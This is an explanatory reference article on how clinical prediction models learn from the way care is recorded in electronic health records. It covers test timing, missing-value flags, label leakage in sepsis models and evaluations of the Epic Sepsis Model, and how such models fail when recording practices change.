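# Clinical prediction models that learn how care is recorded, and how they fail when recording changes

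## How medical records are made and how prediction models use them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses known facts about a patient to estimate the chance that they have a disease or will suffer an event such as a stroke or death. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (2025) gives two established examples. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, and health services use it to judge the quality of surgical units. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, and doctors use it when deciding on preventive treatment.

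Many models now take their inputs directly from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's or clinic's digital record of each patient's orders, results, measurements, notes and codes. Some of the record is structured, with numbers, tick-boxes and codes in fixed fields, and the rest is free text. Staff keep it to care for patients. It may also be used for billing and quality audits, and its contents depend on how a health system treats patients, how its clinicians document and how its software works, according to *Real-World Data* (2024) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software also affects what staff do. Hospitals often set it up to give reminders and block certain orders, to keep staff close to guidelines, according to *Electronic health record implementation and healthcare workers' work characteristics and autonomous motivation* (2022). A model trained on such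 records therefore learns about both the patients and the hospital.

### One patient's entries

Mrs Dunn, 71, is on a general ward of a US hospital with pneumonia. At 8 p.m. a nurse measures her temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation (the share of her haemoglobin that carries oxygen). Ward policy requires these vital signs every four hours, so nurses would fill in the same fields at the same times even if she were almost well. Before closing the form, the nurse has to answer a question about pressure sores. This is a "hard stop", a field that blocks all further work until the nurse fills it in. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, warn that nurses must get past such fields even when the question is irrelevant to the patient.

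The nurse enters nothing about Mrs Dunn's skin and abdomen because both are normal and this hospital charts by exception, meaning that nurses record only abnormal findings. Other US health systems require nurses to confirm each normal finding as "within defined limits", so the same abdomen would have an entry in their records.

At 2.15 a.m. the nurse finds Mrs Dunn restless and takes an extra set of vital signs. The oxygen saturation is a normal 95%, but she types a comment beside it saying that she has turned up the oxygen twice since midnight to keep it there. No policy requires the extra set or the comment. Nurses typically write such comments to alert physicians to a patient who needs more and more oxygen to hold a normal reading, as Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

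The nurse calls the doctor on duty, who orders a lactate test at 3 a.m. Lactate can rise in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors often order the test when they fear sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mrs Dunn's result is normal. At 6 a.m. a technician draws her blood again under a standing order that covers everyone on the ward. Both sets of results go into the same part of the record, although only the 3 a.m. test was ordered because a doctor was worried about her.

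A nurse takes a patient's 4 a.m. vital signs on time but doesn't enter them in the record until 5.10, because a patient two doors down has a cardiac arrest. Rossetti and colleagues (2026) use a similar case to show why a gap in one patient's record need not mean missed care, because the emergency that caused the gap appears only in another patient's record.

At 8 a.m. the day doctor writes a progress note using a template that fills in the latest vital signs and results and supplies standard wording for a normal examination. She corrects the lines about the lungs, adds "restless overnight, now settled", and signs. The template's designer chose most of the words in the note, and the doctor's own thinking appears in a few edits. She also knows that the next shift and the billing department, among others, will read it. In a growing number of clinics, software that listens to the consultation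 writes the first draft.

Mrs Dunn goes home three days later. A coder who has never met her reads the notes and assigns diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The doctors' services are coded from a separate list, Current Procedural Terminology. This coding is done for payment. *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* (2021) recounts that Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, did much to make such codes universal by requiring them in machine-readable form. Coders differ in how they translate doctors' phrases, so two coders may assign different codes to the same stay.

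Finally, the billing office sends a claim. Claims data are the diagnoses, procedures and charges that hospitals and doctors send to an insurer for payment. Mrs Dunn's claim contains no lactate value, no comment about oxygen and no mention of her restless night. It may also change after she leaves, because hospitals correct claims and insurers dispute them. The FDA cautions that the diagnoses in claims data can change for this reason. An illness that nobody treated or billed for during her stay may not appear at all.

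### Physiology, judgement and routine

A data point in a medical record can carry information about the patient's physiology, a clinician's judgement and the institution's routine, and most carry some of each. Suppose the nurse counted 24 breaths a minute at 2.15 a.m., between two scheduled rounds. The number 24 describes Mrs Dunn's breathing. The nurse took the count at that time out of concern for her. The way the hospital runs its wards determines which field, form and time stamp the count is recorded under.

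The distinction matters because the three kinds of information are reliable in different settings. A potassium level of 6.5 millimoles per litre is dangerous in any hospital, but a potassium test at 3 a.m. is a sign that a clinician was worried only where the test isn't routinely ordered at that hour.

This reference uses the term care-process signal for information in the record that comes from what staff did or wrote (that they ordered a test, when, how often) rather than from the measured value. It covers both judgement and routine, which are hard to tell apart in exported data. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, write that every data point in a health record reflects a conscious decision to collect it, based on the patient's condition and on what staff thought necessary. That fits the lactate test well but the 8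 p.m. vital signs badly, because whoever wrote the ward policy decided when to take those, perhaps years earlier. Rossetti and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic account of nursing data, in which an entry exists because it was required, because a nurse judged it worth making, or both. They write that data scientists can safely assume only that a nurse who takes the time to record something optional probably had a good reason.

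Even the measured value usually reflects the patient's care as well as their physiology. Mrs Dunn's oxygen saturation of 95% was measured just after her nurse turned up the oxygen. The record can contain readings from before and after the treatment within the same hour, with nothing in the field to show which is which.

### From past records to a prediction

Suppose the hospital wants to know, at 6 a.m. on the first morning of a stay, which patients are likely to die before discharge. Developers collect perhaps 50,000 past stays, cut each record off at that hour, and label it with whether the patient died before discharge. The cut-off must exclude any information that would not yet have been available at 6 a.m. For example, coders assign diagnosis codes only after a stay ends, so the model can use codes from earlier stays but not from the current one.

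A training program then gives each input a starting weight, calculates a risk for each past patient, compares these risks with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps many times. (For neural networks, which have many layers of weights, each adjustment usually uses a small random batch of patients.) When the fit stops improving, the developers freeze the weights. The hospital's software then takes the same inputs from new patients' live records, applies the weights, and shows staff a risk.

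Training gives weight to any pattern that narrows the gap between predictions and outcomes, whether the pattern reflects a patient's failing heart or a doctor's anxiety. How much the model learns from staff behaviour depends partly on the form in which developers supply the inputs.

| Form of input | Mrs Dunn at 6 a.m. | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Lactate 1.3 millimoles per litre | Mainly physiology |
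| Count | Four sets of vital signs in ten hours | Ward policy for three, a nurse's concern for one |
| Time since last measurement | Three hours since the lactate test | A doctor's worry at 3 a.m. |
| Missing-value flag | Bilirubin: 1 (no test) | Nobody saw a reason to check her liver |
| Words | "Turned up oxygen twice" | A nurse's warning to the doctor |
| Codes | Heart failure, from a stay two years ago | Physiology, a coder's reading and payment rules |

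The flag for missing values shows most plainly how the absence of a measurement becomes an input. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, explain it with a model that predicts death in intensive care from blood pressure, which every patient has on record, and bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails and that doctors measure only in some. In a simple version the formula is:

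log-odds of death = *a* + *b* × bilirubin + *c* × blood pressure + *d* × *M*

Here *M* is 1 if the patient has no bilirubin result and 0 otherwise. The formula still needs a number for bilirubin, so developers fill the gap with an estimate, such as the average among patients who were tested. If training produces *d* = −0.7, then because e^−0.7 is about 0.5, the model gives an untested patient about half the odds of death of a patient with the same blood pressure whose measured bilirubin equals that average. This difference comes entirely from doctors' habit of testing people who look ill, not from the patients' liver function.

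A model can use a count instead of the flag, such as the number of bilirubin tests in the first 24 hours. Other models use the time since the last test to move an old result gradually towards the average. Jeanselme and colleagues note that the number of visits and the time since the last visit serve similar purposes in outpatient data.

Inputs that describe how care was recorded can make up a large part of a model. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) builds models of death in intensive care in layers. The layer that describes the patient's latest state has 42 inputs. Summaries of how each measurement rose, fell or fluctuated over 48 hours bring the total to 326, and a further 184 inputs describe when and how often staff took measurements. For vital signs, the early-warning model of Rossetti and colleagues (2021) uses the number of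 entries instead of their values, with separate counts for usual and unusual hours.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Before a model goes into use, its developers test it on patients whose records were not used to train it. These patients may come from the same hospital and period as the training patients, or from a later year or another hospital, which makes the test harder.

The first is the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might give risks of 40% and 15% to two patients who died, and 20%, 10% and 5% to three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model ranks five of the pairs correctly and one wrongly (15% against 20%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about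 0.83.

The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would therefore leave it unchanged. A patient's predicted risk of 40% would become 0.4%, too low for any doctor to act on, but the AUROC would still be 0.83.

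Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of death and 10 of them die, it is well calibrated for that group. If 20 die, the predicted risk was half the observed rate. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) complain in *Calibration* that researchers check calibration far less often than they check how well a model ranks patients, although doctors and patients base their decisions on the risk itself.

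### When staff change what they do

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The difference may be in the patients, their treatment, or what staff record and how they record it.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways recorded data can change while the patients stay the same. A hospital may introduce a new note template or a new order set, which is a bundle of tests and treatments that a doctor can order together. A routine software update may change the definition of a field. Insurers may start to pay more for one diagnosis than for another. Clinical presence shift is a change in how patients' care is recorded when the patients themselves stay the same.

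Suppose that doctors at Mrs Dunn's hospital have always ordered lactate at night only when they were worried, and that a model trained on their records doubles a patient's predicted odds of death when there is such an order. The hospital then adds lactate to the order set for pneumonia, to run on admission at any hour. A pneumonia patient admitted at night with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The model doubles them to 2 to 9, a risk of about 18%, and does the same for every other pneumonia patient admitted at night. The model immediately becomes miscalibrated, and it also ranks patients less well because the order no longer separates those who worried a doctor from those who did not. A drop in recording is more dangerous. If a ward loses staff and its nurses stop taking extra vital signs, a model that relies on those extra measurements will rate deteriorating patients as safer than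 they are.

It can be reasonable for a model to use staff behaviour as a predictor. A nurse may take extra measurements because she notices restlessness, a grey face or an odd answer. The record often has no field for these signs, but the extra measurements record some of what she noticed indirectly. Sisk and colleagues regard such patterns as an opportunity for prediction, but concede that the link between being measured and falling ill is unlikely to be causal, so it may not hold in another unit or under a new guideline. Introducing the model can also weaken the link, because staff become far more likely to measure the model's inputs.

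A model can be accurate because it has learned staff habits that can change overnight. Testing it on past records from the same hospital and period will not expose this weakness, because the same habits shaped both the training and test data. Later records, or records from elsewhere, can expose it only if they reflect different recording habits. *Validation is not enough* (2026) argues more generally that each of these tests estimates performance under conditions like those of the test data, conditions that rarely last in routine care once a model is in use.

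## What the timing of a laboratory order says about the patient

The timing of Mrs Dunn's 3 a.m. blood test reveals something about her condition that the timing of her routine 6 a.m. test does not. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much of this information a large hospital record holds. For each of many types of laboratory test, it compared how well the result and the timing predicted three-year survival.

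### The Boston study

The study covers 669,452 patients who had at least one visit or stay at Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2005 and July 2006. Their mean age was 43.8. The records contained no dates of death, so the outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive on 27 July 2009. By that measure, 95.0% survived.

The study included every type of test, except HIV tests, that had a numerical result and at least 1,000 patients, 272 in all. For each patient and type of test, the researchers picked one result at random from the year, then looked back as far as July 2001 for the previous test of the same type.

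The study's simplest analysis used only the patient's age, sex and race and whether the patient had had the test, not its result or timing. Whether a test was ordered predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. For 211 of them, patients who had the test were more likely to die than similar patients who did not. Blood gases, which doctors often order when a patient is struggling to breathe, had some of the highest odds of death. For the other 22, tested patients were less likely to die. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

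The authors then built competing models for each test, all starting from age, sex and race. One model added the measured value and the laboratory's flag for a high or low result. Its rival added the hour of the day and the day of the week. Where a patient had two consecutive tests of the same type, both models also used the earlier test, and the timing model gained the number of hours between the two. Leaving out the terms for the earlier test, the timing model was roughly:

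log-odds of survival = age, sex and race + *f*(hour) + *g*(weekday) + *h*(hours since the last test)

This is a generalised additive model, in which the data determine the shapes of *f*, *g* and *h*. The result model needs the same flexibility because very low and very high white blood cell counts are both associated with lower survival, which a straight line can't represent.

### A normal blood count at 4 a.m.

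White blood cell counts rise in conditions such as infection and leukaemia, and fall when bone marrow fails or during some cancer treatments. About a third of the Boston patients had a white blood cell count during the year. Their odds of death were 1.45 times those of patients of the same age, sex and race who did not have the test.

The result mattered, as any doctor would expect. Survival was 94.3% among patients with a normal count, 86.7% with a low one and 87.9% with a high one. But the timing could outweigh it, as these survival rates from Agniel and colleagues show:

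| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 a.m. | 85.4% | At 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. were about twice as likely to die within three years as patients with a low count at 4 p.m. (14.6% versus 7.0%). The contrast was even sharper for the time between tests. Patients with a low count who had gone at least a year without a test survived more often than the study population as a whole.

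The authors explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. That is true of a population made up largely of people who visit clinics by day, but it doesn't mean that each 4 a.m. test was done because a doctor was worried. Early-morning tests came from inpatients far more often than afternoon tests did, so part of the difference in survival reflects only that the patient was in a hospital bed. When the authors took the setting into account, the hour still predicted survival, but less strongly. They also use "ordered" at 4 a.m. and "tested" at 4 a.m. interchangeably, though on a ward the two times often differ because a doctor can order a sample in the afternoon for the next morning's round.

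### How often timing beat the result

Of the 272 types of test, 210 had pairs of consecutive tests that could be modeled. For 36 of these, neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race. Among the other 174, the timing model did better than the result model for 118, or 68%. For 127 of the 210, a model with both kinds of information did better than either alone, so timing and results each added some information that the other lacked.

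Much of timing's advantage over the measured value as a predictor came from the gap between tests. The gap was the best single predictor for 76 types of test, compared with 56 for the value and 47 for the hour of the day. When Agniel and colleagues used only one test per patient, which left no gap to measure, the value was best for 106 of 248 types and the hour for 104. The gap also partly reflects how often staff test someone. If a patient had 30 daily counts during a single admission, a random pick would give a gap of about a day for 29 of the 30.

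Counting how often timing predicted better than the result also doesn't show how small some of the differences may have been. Timing predicted better for haematocrit and the result predicted better for haemoglobin, although both describe the red cells in the same tube of blood and doctors often use them almost interchangeably.

Some of the other differences make more clinical sense. Timing predicted better than the result for sodium, potassium and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), which hospitals measure in large numbers of patients. The result predicted better for lactate, arterial oxygen and troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle). Doctors usually order these tests when they already suspect something serious, so the result does more than the timing to separate patients who are in danger from those who are not.

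In a repeat analysis of readmission within 30 days, the timing of the order predicted the outcome better than the test result did for 56 of 70 tests. The main finding is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to long-term survival. But hospital staff decide whom to readmit, so this check is less independent than it looks.

### Routine draws as a background

Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that hospitals routinely collect blood and urine in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. Patients with acutely worrying signs may have tests outside those hours. *Most daily blood draws were collected during traditional sleep hours* (ACP Hospitalist, 2023) reports that about 39% of ward blood draws at one large US teaching hospital between 2016 and 2019 took place between 4 and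 6.59 a.m. That figure excludes emergency and critical care and each patient's first 24 hours in hospital. On a ward like this, a blood test at 1 a.m. is much more likely than a routine one at 4 a.m. to mean that someone was worried about the patient.

The time of a blood test can be a strong sign that a patient is getting worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients are getting worse. On the morning round, staff take blood from nine in ten patients, whether or not they are getting worse, so 10% of the patients with a morning sample are getting worse, the same share as on the whole ward. At 1 a.m., doctors test 30 of the 100 deteriorating patients and 18 of the 900 stable ones. Of the 48 patients tested at that hour, 62.5% are getting worse, so the timing is informative before anyone has looked at a result. If the hospital moved its routine round to 1 a.m., only about 10% of the patients tested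 then would be getting worse.

Repeat tests are informative in the same way. If a patient would normally have one blood count a day, a second after four hours suggests that the last result or the patient's appearance worried someone. Kervezee and colleagues propose that, in general, the less often a hospital tests at a given hour, the more likely a result from that hour is to be abnormal. They present this as theory and say the true relationship is unknown.

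Hospitals and their units set their own hours for routine blood draws. NEJM Clinician describes a sleep study in two identical general medicine units, where one drew blood at 4 a.m. and the other at 6 a.m. A model with no information about the unit would treat a 4 a.m. sample the same way in both, although 4 a.m. was the routine hour in only one. Early draws wake patients, which gives hospitals a reason to change the hour. At the hospital that ACP Hospitalist describes, draws moved slightly later within three years. Other changes, such as a quality rule that makes lactate tests compulsory, can alter what a particular order indicates about the patient. A sepsis model that depends on orders may flag only patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

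Researchers knew about these patterns before the Boston study. Agniel and colleagues cite work by Hripcsak and Albers, who found that patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have creatinine measured between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Hripcsak and Albers also compared 24 laboratory tests and found that ordering patterns differed between settings such as inpatient stays and day surgery. Similar patterns could arise for different reasons in different settings, so a short gap between tests does not always mean the same thing. In 2014 Pivovarov and colleagues analysed 70 tests in 14,000 patients and showed that the time between consecutive measurements added information beyond the test results.

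Sicker patients also have more tests. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics at a US medical centre and its affiliated hospitals. Anaesthetists grade patients' general health before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease that constantly threatens life, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Developers who keep only patients with many results therefore train their models on an unusually sick group.

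### The glucose rhythm

Sampling habits can also create patterns that look biological. Egi, Bellomo and colleagues (2007), in *Circadian rhythm of blood glucose values in critically ill patients*, analysed 208,362 glucose readings from 8,307 patients in the intensive care units of four hospitals. In every hospital, average glucose varied over the day, by between 0.22 and 0.95 millimoles per litre, and was below the 24-hour average between 5.30 and 6.30 a.m. They interpreted this as a circadian rhythm, a daily cycle in the body.

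Later that year Vogelzang and colleagues pointed out that another possible cause was staff taking more readings from sicker patients. Suppose a stable patient has a glucose of 7 all day, and staff measure it once, at 6 a.m. A sicker patient has a glucose of 11 all day, and staff measure it at 6 a.m., noon, 6 p.m. and midnight. The average reading is 9 at 6 a.m. and 11 at the other three times. A graph of the averages shows a morning dip, although neither patient's glucose has changed.

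A time-weighted average corrects this by counting each reading for the length of time it represents. The stable patient's single reading then stands for the whole day, and the average is 9 throughout. Kervezee and colleagues recount that when Vogelzang's group used time-weighted averages on real data, the effect of time of day shrank greatly. Staff measure more often when a patient is doing badly, so the same distortion affects any prediction model that uses a plain average of a patient's readings.

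Hiemstra, Stenvers and colleagues (2024), in *Daily variation in blood glucose levels during continuous enteral nutrition*, analysed 207,647 readings from 6,929 intensive care patients at another Boston hospital. They used only readings taken during continuous tube feeding, which removed most of the effect of mealtimes, and adjusted for diabetes, insulin, steroids and feeding rate. Glucose still peaked at 9.6 millimoles per litre at 10 a.m. and fell to 8.6 at 2 a.m. The pattern was similar whether the next reading came soon or much later, which is hard to explain by sicker patients having more tests. The swing was also larger in patients who needed a lot of insulin (1.0 to 1.4) than in those who needed none (0.4), as one might expect if the cause were how the body handles sugar.

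These patients probably do have a daily rhythm, but uneven sampling can still exaggerate, hide or shift it. Agniel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their study, because some laboratory values vary over the day for biological reasons. This variation could help a model that combines the hour with the result, but it is a poor explanation for why the hour alone is predictive, because a timing model contains no results.

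### How far the Boston finding goes

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models crude because they wanted to compare two kinds of information, not build a good predictor of death. Each model used a single type of test and left out diagnoses, medicines and smoking. The hour of a white cell count might add little to a full model, because other inputs would already show that the patient was in hospital with, say, advanced cancer. Developers therefore can't use the 68% figure to estimate how much a model with hundreds of inputs depends on timing.

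The records are also twenty years old. The paper suggested that a model of this kind might be useful only at the two hospitals studied, and advised updating such models as care changes. For example, if campaigns against unnecessary testing lead doctors to stop ordering routine blood counts, the counts they still order will be a stronger sign of concern than they were in 2005.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what happens when a model has many results at once. The study used 2.8 million measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer) or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. The researchers trained a transformer, a type of neural network that handles sequences, on 39 routine tests over periods of 10 to 30 days. It predicted which of 162 diagnoses would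 newly appear in a patient's record within about two years. Its average AUROC was 0.734 across the 91 diagnoses with enough cases to assess.

The study limited what the model could learn from how tests were ordered. It excluded specialised tests and averaged repeat results from the same day. A separate model filled in every missing value, and the prediction model's inputs did not show which values had been measured. The prediction model could still use the number of days with measurements and the spacing between them, but not the hour of a test or the choice of tests on a given day.

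In one of two control analyses, a model that used only the number of measurements and the length of time they covered reached an average AUROC of 0.649. Guessing would score 0.5, and this model's improvement over guessing was nearly two thirds of the full model's. Patients with worse results also tend to have more tests, so a model can get much the same information from the results or from the number of tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the full model's accuracy came from counting tests.

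In the other control, Lübberstedt and colleagues shuffled which test's values went into which input, so that a sodium level might go into the haemoglobin input. The overall amount of testing stayed the same, but the AUROC fell to 0.57. They conclude that the model's performance depends on the identity and values of the tests and not on ordering. The evidence that the values matter is strong. The shuffling is a weaker test of whether counts also contributed, since scrambled values may produce errors large enough to hide whatever the model had learned from the counts.

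The study also tested whether the model was merely picking up the tests that doctors order while making a diagnosis. It excluded cases in which the diagnosis appeared within 90 days of the last measurements. The AUROC barely changed for death (0.697 to 0.696) but fell by 0.062 for bacterial infections. The infection result is ambiguous because infections develop within days and many patients have several, so the remaining cases pose a different prediction problem.

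The Munich and Boston results are compatible. Cancer patients have blood tests at nearly every visit, and most values come from fixed panels, so a sodium result usually means only that someone ordered the panel. The Boston records included both such patients and people who had one blood count in a year, and in that mix, whether a doctor ordered a test distinguished sick patients from well ones much better. The outcomes also differ. A new diagnosis enters the record only if someone looks for it, and more tests give doctors more chances to find one. The 0.649 may therefore partly reflect closer surveillance rather than worse health, a problem that affects deaths in the Boston study much less.

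## Models that repeat what clinicians already suspect

When a worried doctor orders a test, the order is useful to a prediction model but much less useful to the doctor, who already suspects a problem. If Mrs Dunn's hospital ran a sepsis model that used orders as inputs, her score would rise soon after the 3 a.m. lactate test, and the alert would go to the person who had just ordered the test.

This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. In sepsis, the trace is often an order for a blood culture, a test that checks whether bacteria grow from a patient's blood. Doctors order cultures because they already suspect a serious infection. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis only when new results show that their organs are failing, perhaps an hour later. If developers let the model use everything recorded before that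 moment, its inputs include the culture order.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients on a ward will develop sepsis, and doctors order cultures for 8 of these 10 and for 9 of the other 90. A model that scores patients 1 if they have a culture order and 0 if they don't would have an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half. Just before the doctors placed their orders, it would have scored everyone 0, for an AUROC of 0.5.

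*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) separates this problem from the use of information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction. A strict cut-off time excludes such information, but it does not exclude a culture order that was already in the record when the model calculated its score.

Sometimes clinicians' orders are also part of the label. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most sepsis researchers now use, a patient counts as possibly infected only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody suspected or treated would therefore count as not having it, and a model that correctly flagged that patient would be marked wrong.

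### Predicting death from the hospital bill

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could perform using almost only clinicians' actions. They used charge records, the itemised lists from which hospitals prepare bills, for 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. One heart attack patient's first-day list includes two troponin tests, a blood culture, a lactate test, aspirin, heparin and a private room with heart monitoring. The list contains no test results, vital signs or notes.

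The researchers' first model used only patients' age, gender, race, marital status and type of insurance. A larger one added facts known at admission, such as whether the patient came through the emergency department and the admitting doctor's specialty. The largest also used every charge up to midnight on the first day, so it covered half an hour of care for a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m.

The team compared its results with the best published results of Rajkomar and colleagues, who in 2018 trained models on the full records of 216,221 patients at two hospitals, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours. The full records held about 217,000 items per patient and the charge data about 120, according to *Behind the paper*, the team's summary for a general audience.

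| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The paper gives the AUROCs of the two smaller models only in a chart, but says that even these models captured most of the signal in the full-record models.

For deaths, the charge model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%, so the full record more than halved the errors. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues nonetheless call the remaining gap modest. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models used different patients.

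The results also don't prove that full-record models depend on clinicians' actions. A ventilator charge reflects a doctor's decision, but it also shows that the patient could not breathe unaided. A model could get much the same information from the patient's oxygen readings. The study does show that a high AUROC is weak evidence that a model has found anything clinicians had missed. It proposes the charge model as a benchmark that other models should beat before anyone offers them as guidance for individual patients.

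In a further experiment, a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than one trained on all patients. The researchers suggest that the same order means different things for different diagnoses, so a model learns more from orders once a doctor has made a diagnosis. But they identified the heart attack patients by a payment category that hospitals assign after discharge, and they concede that choosing the right model on a patient's first day would be a challenge.

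They also describe how such a model could mislead. A doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that relies on the test having been ordered may still rate the patient as high risk. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, the model has begun to change the test-ordering behaviour it learned from.

None of this matters much to a manager who wants to know how many beds and nurses the hospital will need next week. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think a model that has learned doctors' opinions from their actions could be very useful for that purpose.

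### The Epic Sepsis Model before the first order

A sepsis alert is supposed to give clinicians information they don't already have, which is harder. The best-studied example comes from Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical record software. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* cites a statement by Epic's chief executive that the software serves 54% of American patients. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 20 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, using a formula of the same general type as the bilirubin example, with inputs that include antibiotics.

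Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, without counting alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, so the late alerts may explain only part of the gap.

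Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined that head start directly. They took the scores that the model had produced for 77,582 stays at Michigan's academic medical centre between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. As signs that clinicians had recognised it, the researchers used orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. (US hospitals have a reason to act early, because a Medicare quality measure called SEP-1 requires prompt tests and treatment.)

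The researchers then took each patient's highest score within three different periods. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

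The model ranked patients no better than chance before a clinician acted. Kamran and colleagues repeated the test for each kind of order. The AUROC was 0.53 when they kept only scores from before the blood cultures, and 0.61 when they kept only scores from before the fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this fits the idea that the model had learned from their suspicion.

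Another possible explanation is that the record contains little data early in a stay, which would make any model less accurate. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. To allow for this, the researchers divided the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders they had when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before patients met the criteria, although the gap was smaller for patients with more orders.

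They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC was 0.60 before the criteria and 0.51 before any sign of treatment. It lost 0.09, whereas Epic's model lost 0.15. More than half of the drop in Epic's model therefore also occurred in a model that had no orders to copy. Only the remaining 0.06 or so points to orders specifically, and that is a rough figure because the two models differed in other ways. (Nurses' measurements can reflect worry too, so even the comparison model was not free of clinicians' judgement.)

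Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the results. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores. The other patients had a median stay of 86 hours, enough for more than 250 scores, and the highest of 250 scores tends to exceed the highest of 15. This could help explain how an AUROC fell below 0.5. At the hospital's own threshold, the model flagged only one in five sepsis cases before a clinician had acted. That finding matters most in practice, and it doesn't depend on the AUROC.

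### Epic's reply and its second version

TechTarget reported that Epic had responded to the 2021 study by saying that the model was meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and that it had identified sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did. After the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner with no increase in their use.

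The 44% matches the result of a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Cull's study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the new alerts made staff more likely to notice and code mild cases, the death rate among coded patients would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. Still, the Michigan results don't rule out that an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion might speed up treatment, for example by prompting a nurse or pharmacist to act on it.

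Epic also responded by releasing a second version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that it addressed earlier criticisms of the method, including the use of antibiotics as predictors. However, Dutta and colleagues list medication administration and procedures among its inputs, so it still learns from some of what clinicians do. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

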